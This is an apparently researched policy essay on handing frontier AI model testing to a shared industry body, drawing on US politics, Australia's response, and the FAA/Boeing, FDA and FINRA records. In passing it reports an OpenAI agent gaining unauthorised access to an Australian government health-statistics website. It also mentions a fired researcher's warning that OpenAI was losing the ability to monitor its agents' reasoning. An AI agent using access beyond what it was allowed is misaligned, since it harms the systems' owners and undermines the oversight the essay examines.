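Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR during the Hugging Face investigation. In a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI told him orally that it fired him over how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. He suspected that he was really fired for warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. According to KJZZ's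 *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Balesni wrote that OpenAI had accused him of speaking too much to safety organisations and had implied that he leaked intellectual property, which he denied.

OpenAI rejected this account. In a statement quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it said the three had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that its investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what they had described. It also said it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. It declined to argue the individual cases in public, so outsiders don't have the evidence to settle the matter. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, observed that most people outside the company who discussed the case believed the researchers,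 but they had seen no more of the evidence than other outsiders.

Balesni also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to break with METR. That had not happened by November, when METR was one of the four evaluators OpenAI had signed. The effect on the remaining staff may last longer. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. Even if OpenAI's account is correct, an engineer who has followed the case will probably consult a lawyer before answering an evaluator's question.

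Anthropic acknowledged in September that no standards yet existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. Without standards, an employer can decide after a conversation whether it was cooperation or a leak. A shared body's agreement with each developer could list the subjects that the developer's staff may discuss without permission and send disputes to an arbitrator. Staff would also need legal protection. California's 2025 law on frontier AI protects employees responsible for managing the most serious risks if they report a danger to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or someone inside the company with the power to deal with it. Legislators would have to add a private evaluation body to that list to give staff the same protection when they speak to it.

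## Political costs of testing directly and of delegating

A shared body needs several things from politicians, including legal protection for employees who talk to evaluators, and politicians will consider the political costs of providing them. A decision has a political cost if whoever makes it loses support or sovereignty, or takes blame for it. A government that tests models itself angers users and investors if it blocks a popular one, and takes the blame if it passes a dangerous one. Delegating the tests can reduce those costs, but the government gives up some control and may get the blame anyway. Political scientists have described three political reasons to delegate and one to refuse.

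### Shifting the blame

Morris Fiorina asked in 1982 why American legislators hand regulation to agencies instead of writing precise rules for courts to enforce. One of his answers was that voters connect an agency's decisions less closely with the legislators who created it. Legislators lose some credit for the benefits of regulation but also escape some blame for its costs.

Suppose a minister expects testing models directly to bring 6 units of blame and 4 of credit, a net loss of 2. Delegating to a separate body would leave the minister with a third of the blame and half of the credit, or 2 units of each. The minister would then break even, so delegating is better. If testing were popular enough to bring 10 units of credit, the minister would gain 4 by testing directly and only 3 by delegating.

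In *The Blame Game* (2011), Christopher Hood argued that officials often care more about avoiding blame than about earning credit, because the public notices losses more than gains. One strategy is to arrange responsibilities so that somebody else is in charge when things go wrong. Björn Bartling and Urs Fischbacher found in a 2012 laboratory experiment that this can work. One participant could choose between a fair and an unfair division of money, or leave the choice to another participant. When the division was unfair, the people who lost out mostly punished whoever had chosen it, even if the first participant had delegated the choice.

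Whether delegation reduces blame may depend on who receives the work. Oliver James and colleagues asked 1,000 people in England in 2016 about badly maintained streets. Respondents blamed local politicians less if a unit inside the council managed the work than if the politicians managed it themselves, but hiring a private company did not reduce the blame. Street maintenance is very different from biological weapons risk, but the result suggests that an industry-run evaluator would protect a minister from blame less than a public evaluator would.

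If governments want to avoid blame, they should delegate testing when they expect little credit for it. They should also delegate the verdict, since voters can blame a minister who could have overruled a bad verdict and didn't. Governments that expect credit should do the testing themselves. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, presents AI safety as a field his country can lead. He wants world leaders to ratify a global AI agreement at the G20 summit in Manchester in November 2027, according to WSOC-TV's *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles*.

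### Protecting testing from the next government

Terry Moe argued that politicians insulate an agency because they expect to lose power, but insulation also limits the politicians who create the agency. Suppose a government that favours testing gains 10 units from an agency it controls and 6 from an independent one. A hostile successor would make the first agency worthless but could not affect the second. The expected value of the controlled agency is then 10 units multiplied by the government's chance of staying in power, so the government should choose independence only if that chance is below 60%. Rui de Figueiredo similarly argued in 2002 that groups that rarely win elections have the most reason to insulate their policies when they do win.

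This motive should lead supporters of testing to delegate shortly before they expect to lose office, and to do it by statute, because the next president can immediately revoke an executive order.

### Making a contested decision look neutral

In *Why States Act through Formal International Organizations* (1998), Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal used the term "laundering" to describe how a policy that would be unacceptable if one state imposed it on another can become acceptable if an independent organisation carries it out. A government that would refuse economic instructions from Washington may accept much the same conditions from the International Monetary Fund.

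Endorsement by an outside body can also help a government at home. Terrence Chapman and Dan Reiter found in 2004 that a US president's approval rose by up to nine points more in a military crisis if the UN Security Council had supported the action. The Council's members often disagree with the United States, so voters can learn something from their support that they could not learn from a close ally's.

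For AI, this motive is strongest where a verdict would otherwise look self-interested, as when a government freezes one company's model or a developer declares its own model safe. Either sponsor would have to let the body rule against it occasionally, or nobody would believe the body was neutral.

### Accepting somebody else's verdict

A state that lets an outside body decide which models its citizens may use gives up some authority over its own territory. Abbott and Snidal called such losses "sovereignty costs" in a 2000 article on international law. They argued that these losses are especially large in national security, and that states can reduce them by agreeing to vaguer duties or giving no one the power to judge disputes.

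States with their own developers or testers will therefore probably be the most reluctant to accept a foreign assessment. Poorer states might accept one because they have no alternative, although some are trying to develop their own. A new AI standards centre in Eswatini aims, among other things, to reduce dependence on external assessments, according to Omelo in *Africa seeks control of AI safety as Eswatini launches standards centre*.

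| Consideration | Who should delegate testing | Authority they should give |
|---|---|---|
| Blame | Governments that expect more blame than credit | The verdict |
| Fear of successors | Supporters of testing who expect to lose power | The verdict, protected by statute |
| Appearance of neutrality | Governments and developers whose own verdict would look self-interested | Enough to rule against its sponsor |
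| Sovereignty | Mainly states without testers or developers | Tests and advice, but not the verdict |

### From a White House plan to an industry plan

The Trump administration had been arguing about these costs before Hassabis published his design. In May 2026 David Sacks, an investor who advises Trump on AI, persuaded him to scrap an order that would have subjected models to an extended government review, according to Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI*. Trump signed a weaker version in June at the urging of Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles. That version ruled out requiring developers to get permission before releasing a model, as National Law Review's *Tug of War* (2026) explains.

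By 18 July the White House had a proposal much like Hassabis's. Eastland and Cook reported in *US considers creating Finra-like watchdog to vet advanced AI models* that Bessent had helped develop a plan for an independent regulator that would report to the Securities and Exchange Commission. Wall Street and Silicon Valley would both help set the safety standards. The plan did not yet specify which tests the regulator would use or who would fund it.

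In August officials circulated a draft executive order for a self-regulatory organisation covering the developers of the most advanced models. The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* and Hess's *US still pinning down AI approach* (2026) reported that the order had stalled by the end of the month. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that developers use, had told Trump that they were worried about who would run the body. They also feared that it would concentrate power in OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Hindustan Times also lists Elon Musk as an opponent, although he had publicly praised Hassabis's proposal in July. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) reports that Musk later suggested that competing developers test one another's models, which would not need a central body.

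In early September, Washington was still considering two options for a regulator, and industry would have run both (Constantin, 2026, *Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run*). The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government did more, according to a Chinese account of reporting by The Information (李, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*). On 15 September, OpenAI confirmed that the three companies were working on a standards body (The Straits Times, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*). Nine days later, The Information reported that the body was tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and that the companies planned to launch it without government oversight.

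### What the authority would do

According to 李, the authority would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting safety incidents, specify how developers should carry out their earlier voluntary promises, and accredit auditors. It would also set the benchmarks used to decide which models need evaluation.

The working group had not agreed on whether the authority should run tests itself. CAISI already does some of this work, but some members doubted it had the resources to test increasingly complex models and wanted to add to the tests it runs. Others had not settled how the two organisations would divide the work. If the authority only accredits auditors, developers could still choose a lenient one. In either case, developers would apparently still judge the results and decide on release, since Stan found no account of any enforcement powers.

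In early December 2026 the authority still appeared to be a plan. A news aggregator had reported a formal launch in early October, but no established outlet seems to have confirmed it. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, asked other developers on 30 November to agree on common limits. They argued that common standards would let developers be cautious without losing ground to rivals, as OpenAI had when it paused training in September. They would have had good reason to mention an authority that had already started work, but their request does not prove that none existed, because a new authority might not have had time to write any standards.

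Hassabis stepped down from running Google's AI work in August and is now chair of Google DeepMind, where he intends to spend more time on policy, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026).

### Which motives fit

The wish to avoid blame explains the July proposal fairly well. Anthropic and OpenAI had both complained that Washington's improvised interventions were excessive. Wiles was reviewing the proposal, and Eastland and Cook note that she usually takes up a policy only when it carries political risk for the president. Bessent worried that AI-led cyberattacks could cause havoc in the banking system, and a Treasury secretary would get much of the blame if they did. But officials who only wanted to prevent those attacks would have behaved the same way.

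Trump's refusal is harder to explain as an attempt to avoid blame, unless he had an easier way to avoid it. Sacks offered one when he said, "It is the responsibility of these companies to maintain control of their products." If voters accept that, the government doesn't need an evaluator to take the blame. Without an evaluator, it also avoids warnings that it might later have to explain ignoring. Trump may also have believed that regulation would help China overtake the United States, as he often says.

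There is little sign that anyone in the White House wanted to protect testing from a future government. The officials who favoured a regulator planned to create it by executive order, the form a successor could most easily undo. They may have had no choice, because Congress was making little progress before the November elections.

The developers' plan is consistent with a wish to look neutral. According to 李, the working group considered leaders from both political camps, including Sriram Krishnan, a former AI adviser to Trump, Arati Prabhakar, who directed the White House science office under Joe Biden, and the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice. Possible scientific advisers included Beth Barnes, who founded METR, and Paul Christiano, who advises CAISI and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Nobody had yet approached some of these people. Bipartisan leadership could reassure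 politicians, but Christiano's two positions show how hard it is to find an expert with no ties to the organisations involved.

Not everyone has been reassured. Vice President JD Vance said that requests for regulation from so many developers felt like "a bit of a Trojan horse". Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. A shared body cannot make its sponsors' decisions look neutral to people who already think it serves the sponsors.

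### What governments did instead

On 29 September Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, his preferred term for AI. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), the accord is one page long and voluntary. Each company promises to monitor its models for dangers such as hacking and help with biological weapons, to have an internal team check those controls, and to accept outside audits and board oversight. NDTV Profit listed Meta, Nvidia and Musk's xAI among the signatories. Leaders of all three had reportedly opposed the industry-funded regulator, so they evidently objected more to that body and the people likely to lead it than to outside audits that each company arranges for itself.

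Trump called the arrangement self-policing, and his administration had not explained how it would monitor compliance, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). The arrangement does the president very little political harm at first, but if a signatory's model causes a disaster, he could be blamed for having put his name to the arrangement.

Australia chose to regulate directly. In June an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a government website for health statistics. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese disclosed the breach on 23 September, and seven weeks later his government announced that it would legislate. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) reports that frontier developers operating in Australia would have to maintain security controls, manage serious risks, report incidents quickly and allow independent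 evaluation of their models. A new regulator would enforce these duties with significant penalties, and Australia's AI Safety Institute would supply the technical expertise.

Australia's announcement is what we would expect from a government concerned about both blame and sovereignty. A foreign company's AI agent had intruded on a public service, so the government could expect credit for acting and would have found it awkward to leave the matter to an American body. But the announcement doesn't include a draft law or a starting date, define which models it covers, or settle who would carry out the independent evaluations. Australia could still accept a shared body's tests and leave enforcement to its own regulator.

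The Paris call for AI safety and security has more signatories but requires less of governments. Canada, France, Bahrain, Finland, Norway and the Netherlands signed it with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and Cohere, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. The companies agreed to allow some independent testing, give early warnings and shut systems down when things go wrong. Governments give up little sovereignty by signing, because the call does not submit any of them to another's verdict. It remains unclear how anyone would enforce the call. The United States and China did not sign. Neither did Google, so only two of the Standards Authority's three founders have made these promises.

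| Arrangement | Participants | Who would check models | Can anyone enforce it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic | Undecided | No powers announced |
| White House accord | US government and six companies | Each company's staff and outside auditors | No |
| Australia's plan | Frontier developers operating there | Independent evaluators, not yet specified | A new regulator, once the law passes |
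| Paris call | Six governments and ten companies | Independent testers, not yet specified | No means announced |

### After the midterm elections

Democrats won sweeping victories in the November 2026 midterm elections and will control the new Congress. It meets in January 2027, about when the Standards Authority hopes to launch. In *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development*, do Rosario (2026) expects closer scrutiny of technology companies and new attempts to pass safety rules. Some lawmakers are discussing a Senate committee to coordinate AI policy.

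If the pattern that Epstein and O'Halloran found under divided government holds, the new Congress should want an evaluator that the White House cannot direct. But Trump can veto a bill creating one, and overriding him takes two-thirds of both chambers. It may be easier for Congress to use the funding bills it has to pass every year to raise CAISI's budget or require it to resume publishing its findings.

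Developers also disagree about how far federal law should limit state law. In June OpenAI proposed a federal framework that would adopt the main provisions of recent state laws and stop states from going further, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). Amodei would treat federal law as a minimum in most areas. Democrats also gained governorships, and states that write their own rules will have less use for a voluntary body unless it saves them work.

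### Whom voters can hold responsible

Critics of delegation argue that it hides responsibility from voters. Voters can remove a minister who accepts too much risk of a catastrophe, but they can't remove the board of an industry body. If a model that followed the Standards Authority's rules caused a disaster, the developer could say it had met the standard, the authority could say it only wrote the standard, and the White House could say that companies police themselves.

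Recent statements of principle do little to prevent this. In December 2026 executives from several developers, including Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, attended a launch of AI principles that King Charles convened. The principles say that developers and deployers should share "a proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms". The National reports that they are not intended to shape future regulation, so somebody else would have to decide how much responsibility each party bears.

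A separate body can make responsibility easier to see. If it publishes a pass mark and a result, a minister who allows a model that failed onto the market has to defend the decision. Voters cannot judge the current arrangement, since the government's testing framework is secret and CAISI has stopped publishing. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice told the Associated Press that officials should explain such decisions in public because so much depends on them.

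I'd accept that reply only for a body that publishes and leaves the release decision to a named official. The Standards Authority does neither, based on what its founders have disclosed.

### Whether self-regulation forestalls law

An industry body may also satisfy politicians enough that they never pass a binding law. Neil Malhotra, Benoît Monin and Michael Tomz tested this in 2019 with experiments on voters, environmental activists and government officials. Hearing about fairly modest voluntary programmes made all three groups less likely to seek stricter regulation. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry had joined.

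Self-regulation that pre-empts government rules does not always hurt the public. In 1994 US senators proposed a federal commission to rate video games, and dropped the idea after the industry created its own ratings board. In undercover tests by the Federal Trade Commission, the share of underage shoppers who could buy games rated for mature players fell from 85% in 2000 to 13% in 2012. But a shop's mistakes are easy to detect, because anyone can send a teenager in to try to buy a game.

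The chemical industry's record is worse. After a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, American manufacturers set up a safety and environmental programme called Responsible Care. It originally had no outside verification or serious penalties. Andrew King and Michael Lenox found in 2000 that its members were reducing their pollution more slowly than other companies. In 2013 Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger estimated that members' plants produced about 16% more pollution, weighted by toxicity, than comparable plants outside the programme. An AI body that cannot verify what its members tell it or punish them looks more like early Responsible Care than the games board.

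A voluntary industry body can make a binding law less likely, so whether it is worth having depends on how likely the law was without it. Suppose the law would prevent 10 units of harm, and the body would prevent 4 if no law passed. If the body cuts the law's chance of passing from 30% to 10%, the harm prevented rises from 3 units to 4.6 on average. If it cuts the chance from 60% to 20%, the average falls from 6 units to 5.2. This objection to a voluntary body was therefore weaker in the summer of 2026, when the president had ruled out compulsory approval, than it is after the midterms.

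The evidence so far is mixed. The White House made agreement within the industry a condition for doing more itself, which is close to what critics fear. But the planned authority did not stop Australia, and California Governor Gavin Newsom published recommendations on 18 November that the state, not companies, should set baseline standards and require independent testing from training to deployment. The state could also order a dangerous model shut down, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026).

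At least one founder, Anthropic, says it wants binding law. Its CEO, Amodei, has asked for compulsory tests and audits by government agencies or government-approved third parties, and for officials to be able to block a model's release, training or internal use. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) adds that he wants developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successor. His request is decent evidence that Anthropic does not see the authority as a substitute for law, but weaker evidence of how Google and OpenAI see it. Legislators could protect themselves by treating the authority's standards as a first draft of their own and setting a date for replacing them.

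### Whether tests shut out smaller developers

A test that costs every developer the same amount is a much greater burden for a small one. Specialists consulted by Stein and colleagues estimated that auditing one model takes 43 to 420 person-months. At the $182,000 salary in their data, that is about $650,000 to $6.4 million, excluding computing costs. The higher figure is 0.06% of a year's revenue for a company that earns $10 billion, but 32% for a start-up that earns $20 million.

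The large companies would also help decide what the test contains and could, without any bad intent, choose standards that suit the way they already work. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said he was "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that ask for exemptions from competition law while lobbying for new rules. He warned that this could be seen as "moat digging".

Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, can't monitor their users or withdraw a model after release. A standard that required developers to do either would exclude every open-weight model, including harmless ones.

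Supporters of testing can answer much of this criticism by exempting small models, as Hassabis proposed, and charging developers according to revenue. Standards can also measure the harm a model could do, however its developer distributes it. An open-weight model that gives real help with a weapon would then fail, as it should, because users can remove its safeguards.

The opponents also have their own interests. Nvidia sells chips to companies that want to train models quickly, and Meta competes with all three founders. Their concern about concentrated power may still be right, but the small developers it is supposed to protect were not as well placed to raise it with the president.

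Leaving rivals out would be a poor solution. 李 reports that Meta and many open-weight developers would probably fall outside the first round of evaluations, though stronger models might bring them in later. Exclusion spares them the cost of evaluation but also denies them a say in the first standards, which will be hard to change once auditors have built their work around them. A better arrangement would give small and open-weight developers seats on the committee that writes the tests before any of them has to be tested.

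### Whether other governments would accept an American verdict

A foreign government has reasons to doubt the verdict of a body in the United States, even if the body's staff are honest. The body's founders sell the models it would judge. The US government has also shown that it will treat foreigners differently. Its export controls in June blocked foreign nationals from using Anthropic's best models. The body might also pay little attention to harms in other languages or to public systems outside the United States.

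Governments sometimes stop trusting a much more established American authority. Countries had long relied on the Federal Aviation Administration's certification of Boeing aircraft. After a second 737 Max crashed in March 2019, China grounded the model two days before the FAA did, and European regulators later did their own review before letting it fly again.

Governments can benefit from foreign tests without accepting a foreign verdict. Since January 2024 Britain's medicines regulator has offered a faster procedure for drugs that certain foreign regulators have already approved, but it still makes the final decision. An AI body could give each government the full record of its tests and let the government apply its own pass mark or repeat the tests it considered most important. This would be much easier for governments politically than accepting a binding international verdict, and it would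 keep most of the savings from shared testing.

This would not satisfy China, which wants a global organisation that the United States does not lead, and it would not help against a developer that refuses to submit its models. It could work for countries such as Australia, which wants independent evaluations but has not decided who should do them. Britain is trying to form a regulatory "coalition of the willing" through the G20. Members of that coalition could ask for access to the full test records in return for recognising the body's work.

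## How principals keep control of the body

A government that applies its own pass mark to a shared body's test records still relies on the body to have tested the right things carefully. The resulting agency loss can include capture by the developers the body tests, drift, or slack. A body drifts if it pursues an aim that nobody gave it, for instance by testing what is easy to score and neglecting what is dangerous. It slacks if it does less work than its principals pay for. All three can produce the same clean report on a dangerous model, so principals need ways to check the testing itself.

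### The tools and what they cost

A principal that appoints the body's leaders can choose people who share its aims, and can correct them later if it can also dismiss them. But leaders who could lose their jobs over a finding make poor trustees. Thomas (2026) argues in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* that US agencies can no longer offer a stable compromise, because the president can now remove the heads of independent agencies at will. He would rely on the body's board to keep it independent. Governors would serve staggered terms of more than four years, only the board could remove them, and a supervising agency could veto new ones. Each new independent governor would need majority support from both the industry governors and the sitting independent ones. Thomas wants governors whom the industry respects, but this rule would also let developers reject anyone likely to be hard on them.

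Principals can also cut the body's budget, but a cut reduces good testing as well as bad. Cuts do more damage if models pass by default when they aren't evaluated in time. The Institute for Security and Technology examined a proposed federal framework that would require CAISI to evaluate each frontier model but let the developer release it if CAISI missed the deadline. A government could then allow models to be released without evaluation by leaving CAISI short of staff. Thomas would fund the body through a levy on companies that supply computing power, with upper and lower limits set by statute.

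Procedural requirements take little effort for the principal to oversee, because a law can make the body publish its reasons and consult the people it affects, and outsiders can check whether it did. But a body can follow every step and still do shallow work. Thomas expects that a self-regulatory organisation without outside pressure would write one set of rules that satisfied the statute and then stop. He would let the supervisor request a rule by a fixed date and write the rule itself if the response was inadequate. This threat works only if the supervisor is able to write a decent rule.

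In *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (1984), Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz compared two ways legislators can oversee an agency. With "police patrols", legislators inspect a sample of the agency's work. With "fire alarms", they give people rights, such as access to information and appeals, and wait for complaints. McCubbins and Schwartz argued that Congress prefers fire alarms because other people do most of the searching for problems.

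Relying on complaints to oversee an AI evaluator would work badly, because most complaints would come from developers. A developer whose model fails will complain right away, but if a dangerous model passes, the people it will harm don't know it yet. The principal would therefore hear that the body is too strict and seldom that it is too lenient. Rival developers could partly correct this, since each wants the others examined closely. The body's staff could also help, since they know which tests they skipped, if the law protects them when they speak up.

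Retesting a sample of models, a form of patrol, avoids this bias, but there are few models to sample. Suppose the body evaluates 15 major models a year and misses a danger in three of them. A supervisor that retests three models at random has a 52% chance of picking at least one of these. If each retest of a dangerous model finds the danger 70% of the time, the chance of catching at least one mistake that year falls to 38%. The supervisor might do better to repeat a fifth of the individual tests on every model, which would reveal careless work sooner.

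As a last resort, a principal can withdraw from the body. It then has to find another evaluator or go without one, so its threat to leave is more believable if it has kept some testers of its own. It can also take back only part of the work, as the US aviation regulator did with Boeing.

### When the principals disagree

Political scientists distinguish between a collective principal, whose members agree on instructions before giving them, and multiple principals, who each give their own. A shared body could have either. Members can find it hard to agree even if they vote.

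Suppose two developers and a government have to choose between three packages. "Quick" means five days of testing and published results. "Strict" means 30 days and published results. "Secret" means 20 days and unpublished results.

| Principal | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer A, which wants to launch soon | Quick | Secret | Strict |
| Developer B, which wants to see what its rivals got away with | Strict | Quick | Secret |
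| Government, which wants secrecy and dislikes rushed tests | Secret | Strict | Quick |

In majority votes, Quick beats Secret, Secret beats Strict, and Strict beats Quick. The body's director can therefore get any of the three results by choosing the order of the votes. A director who prefers Strict would first hold a vote between Quick and Secret, which Quick wins, and then one between Quick and Strict, which Strict wins.

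If every change needs unanimous consent, the director doesn't have to arrange votes. Each package is somebody's favourite, so whichever one the body adopts first will stay. Thomas Hammond and Jack Knott similarly argued in 1996 that a US agency has more freedom when the president and the two chambers of Congress can't agree on how to correct it.

Disagreement between principals could also leave the body unable to act. If developer B won't submit models to a body that keeps results secret, and the government won't share intelligence with a body that publishes them, no set of rules satisfies both.

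The principals can avoid the voting problem by settling one question at a time. On length, the middle preference is 20 days, so 20 days wins. On publication, suppose A is mildly in favour because it expects to pass. A and B then outvote the government, and the results are published. This combination, which nobody proposed, would beat all three original packages.

A government with secrets to protect may not accept being outvoted. A Council on Foreign Relations proposal suggests three tiers of disclosure: public ratings, findings that only the developer sees, and classified details of dangerous capabilities. The tiers would be in place from the first day, because governments tend to classify more and more when nobody has defined the limits.

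### Boeing's inspectors

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify an aircraft design before airlines can fly it, and has long let manufacturers' employees do much of the work on its behalf. It used to choose those employees individually. A 2005 rule allowed it to authorise a whole company, which then selected and managed them. Boeing worked under such an authorisation from 2009. Roughly 45 FAA staff oversaw about 1,500 Boeing employees.

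The FAA initially delegated 28 of the 737 MAX's 87 certification plans to Boeing, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91. The delegated plans came to include the one covering MCAS, software that could push the aircraft's nose down by moving part of the tail. Boeing's early safety assessment assumed MCAS would move it by at most 0.6 degrees. Boeing later raised this to 2.5 degrees and let the software act at low speed on the reading of a single sensor, but key FAA engineers never saw a full assessment of the new version. Faulty sensor readings triggered MCAS on flights in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

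An international panel of aviation regulators concluded in 2019 that the FAA had been too little involved to judge Boeing's work on the MCAS software independently. Information about the software had reached separate groups in fragments. The House transportation committee reported in 2020 that Boeing had withheld important information. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of responding employees who did certification work for the FAA said they perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The committee also found that FAA managers had overruled their own specialists after Boeing objected, including on how well the design protected the rudder cables from engine debris.

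An advisory committee to the transportation secretary concluded in January 2020 that the delegation system was effective and that the FAA should improve it rather than abandon it. The FAA's acting head had told senators that doing all the work in-house would take about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion.

Congress kept delegation but tightened the rules for it in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. The FAA must now approve each new member of a company's certification unit and give members direct access to FAA advisers. Manufacturers must disclose details of safety-critical systems, and supervisors who interfere with unit members face fines. The FAA must also check a manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react to a critical system before delegating the assessment.

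The law did not fully separate the inspectors from their employer. In February 2024, an expert panel created by the law reported that Boeing's structure still allowed retaliation against unit members through pay and furlough rankings. The FAA had also taken back the job of issuing the final certificate for each new 737 MAX in 2019. In September 2025 it let Boeing issue some of these certificates again, with Boeing and FAA inspectors alternating weeks. This saves labour and lets the FAA regularly compare Boeing's inspections with its own.

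Boeing's unit resembles a developer's in-house test team more than a shared body, because its members worked for the company that wanted approval. A shared body would remove that conflict, but the mistake with MCAS could still happen again if a developer changed a model after the evaluators assessed it. Kalkar and colleagues would limit each finding to the version tested and require another review after an update. That rule depends on developers telling the body about every change.

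### Mistakes that nobody sees

Patients and journalists can identify the victims when a regulator approves a harmful drug, but often nobody knows who died because it delayed a good one. A regulator that wants to avoid blame will therefore be too cautious.

The same could happen with AI models. Suppose that releasing a dangerous model costs the public 100 units and blocking a safe one costs 10. The public is better off if the body blocks any model whose chance of being dangerous is above 9.1%. But suppose the body takes the full blame for a disaster and only a tenth of the blame for a needless delay. It will then block models at a much lower level of risk, unless it also depends on the developers' goodwill:

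| What the body loses by its mistakes | Chance of danger above which it blocks the model |
|---|---|
| The public's full loss in both cases | 9.1% |
| 100 for a disaster, 1 for a needless delay | 1% |
| The same, plus 8 in goodwill whenever it blocks a model | 8.9% |
| The same, plus 30 in goodwill whenever it blocks a model | 30.7% |

Blame and dependence can nearly cancel out, as in the third row, but only by luck.

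Sam Peltzman found in 1973 that the number of new drugs reaching the US market each year fell by more than half after a 1962 law required proof that drugs worked. He concluded that patients had lost more than they gained from the law. Critics replied that the decline had begun earlier and that many of the missing drugs would have been useless. In 2019, Leah Isakov, Andrew Lo and Vahid Montazerhodjat compared the harm of approving a bad drug with the harm of rejecting a good one, disease by disease. They found the usual standard of proof too strict for the deadliest diseases, such as pancreatic cancer, and too lenient for some milder ones.

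Victims of delay can make themselves visible to a regulator. Daniel Carpenter found in 2002 that the Food and Drug Administration approved drugs faster for diseases with richer patient organisations and more media coverage. In 2004 he showed that a regulator can favour established companies without being captured, because it knows more about them. An AI evaluation body that passes Google's models faster than a start-up's may simply know Google better, so the difference alone would be weak evidence of capture.

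An AI evaluator would probably face less pressure to be strict than a drug regulator does. Needless delays would be more visible than in drug regulation because the developers waiting for approval are few, rich and well organised. Harmful approvals would be less visible because a criminal who used a model to plan an attack is unlikely to say which model it was. Principals should therefore ask for figures on both kinds of error, including near misses involving models that passed.

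### FINRA's record

A body like the one Hassabis proposed would have a federal supervisor, as FINRA does. FINRA's board has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry, according to Thomas. The Council on Foreign Relations piece warns of "composition drift", in which public governors acquire new conflicts of interest and the board's attention moves away from the public. This could happen without any change in the number of public seats.

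The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) approves FINRA's rules, can rewrite them, and hears appeals against its penalties. According to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, a 1934 law at first left stock exchanges largely to govern themselves. An early SEC chairman compared the government's role to keeping a loaded shotgun behind the door. After self-regulation fell short, Congress gave the SEC much more control over rules and discipline in 1975.

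Critics find different faults with FINRA's discipline. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) reports a former enforcement chief's view that FINRA's fines are too low, and that some large firms find it cheaper to pay one occasionally than to comply. In the first year that FINRA could label high-risk brokerages "restricted", it labelled none. A consultancy said at least 13 deserved the label, but the consultancy advises securities litigation firms and may be quick to see misconduct. In a more systematic study published in 2019, Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru found that about 7% of US financial advisers had a record of misconduct, and that 44% of those who lost their jobs over it found another in the industry within a year.

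Brokers complain that FINRA is harsh and that the SEC is slow to correct it. The New Civil Liberties Alliance's *NCLA Asks Fourth Circuit to Shutter FINRA's Illegal 'Private' Enforcement Regime* (2026) describes Frank Black's ten-year dispute, in which he waited four years for the SEC to decide his first appeal. The alliance campaigns against regulators' powers, but whatever one thinks of its politics, such a delay would make an appeal useless to an AI developer, because its model would be obsolete by the time of the decision. When the SEC cancelled $1.6 million in FINRA fines against another firm, the firm's lawyers called it "extremely rare", according to The Wealth Advisor's *SEC Rebukes FINRA On $1.6 Million Broker Fine*. The SEC therefore has much more power over FINRA's discipline than it uses.

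### Alpine Securities v. FINRA

The best-known legal challenge to FINRA comes from Alpine Securities, a brokerage in Salt Lake City. AltsWire's *Court Dismisses Alpine's Constitutional Challenge to FINRA Authority* reports that in March 2022 a FINRA panel found that Alpine had misused customers' funds and charged unfair prices. The panel barred the firm and ordered it to pay more than $2.3 million in restitution. Alpine sued that October. While Alpine's appeal within FINRA was pending, FINRA began a faster procedure to expel the firm, having concluded that it had broken a cease-and-desist order more than 35,000 times.

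Alpine argued that FINRA was either part of the government, in which case the president should have appointed its officers, or private, in which case it held powers that only a government may use.

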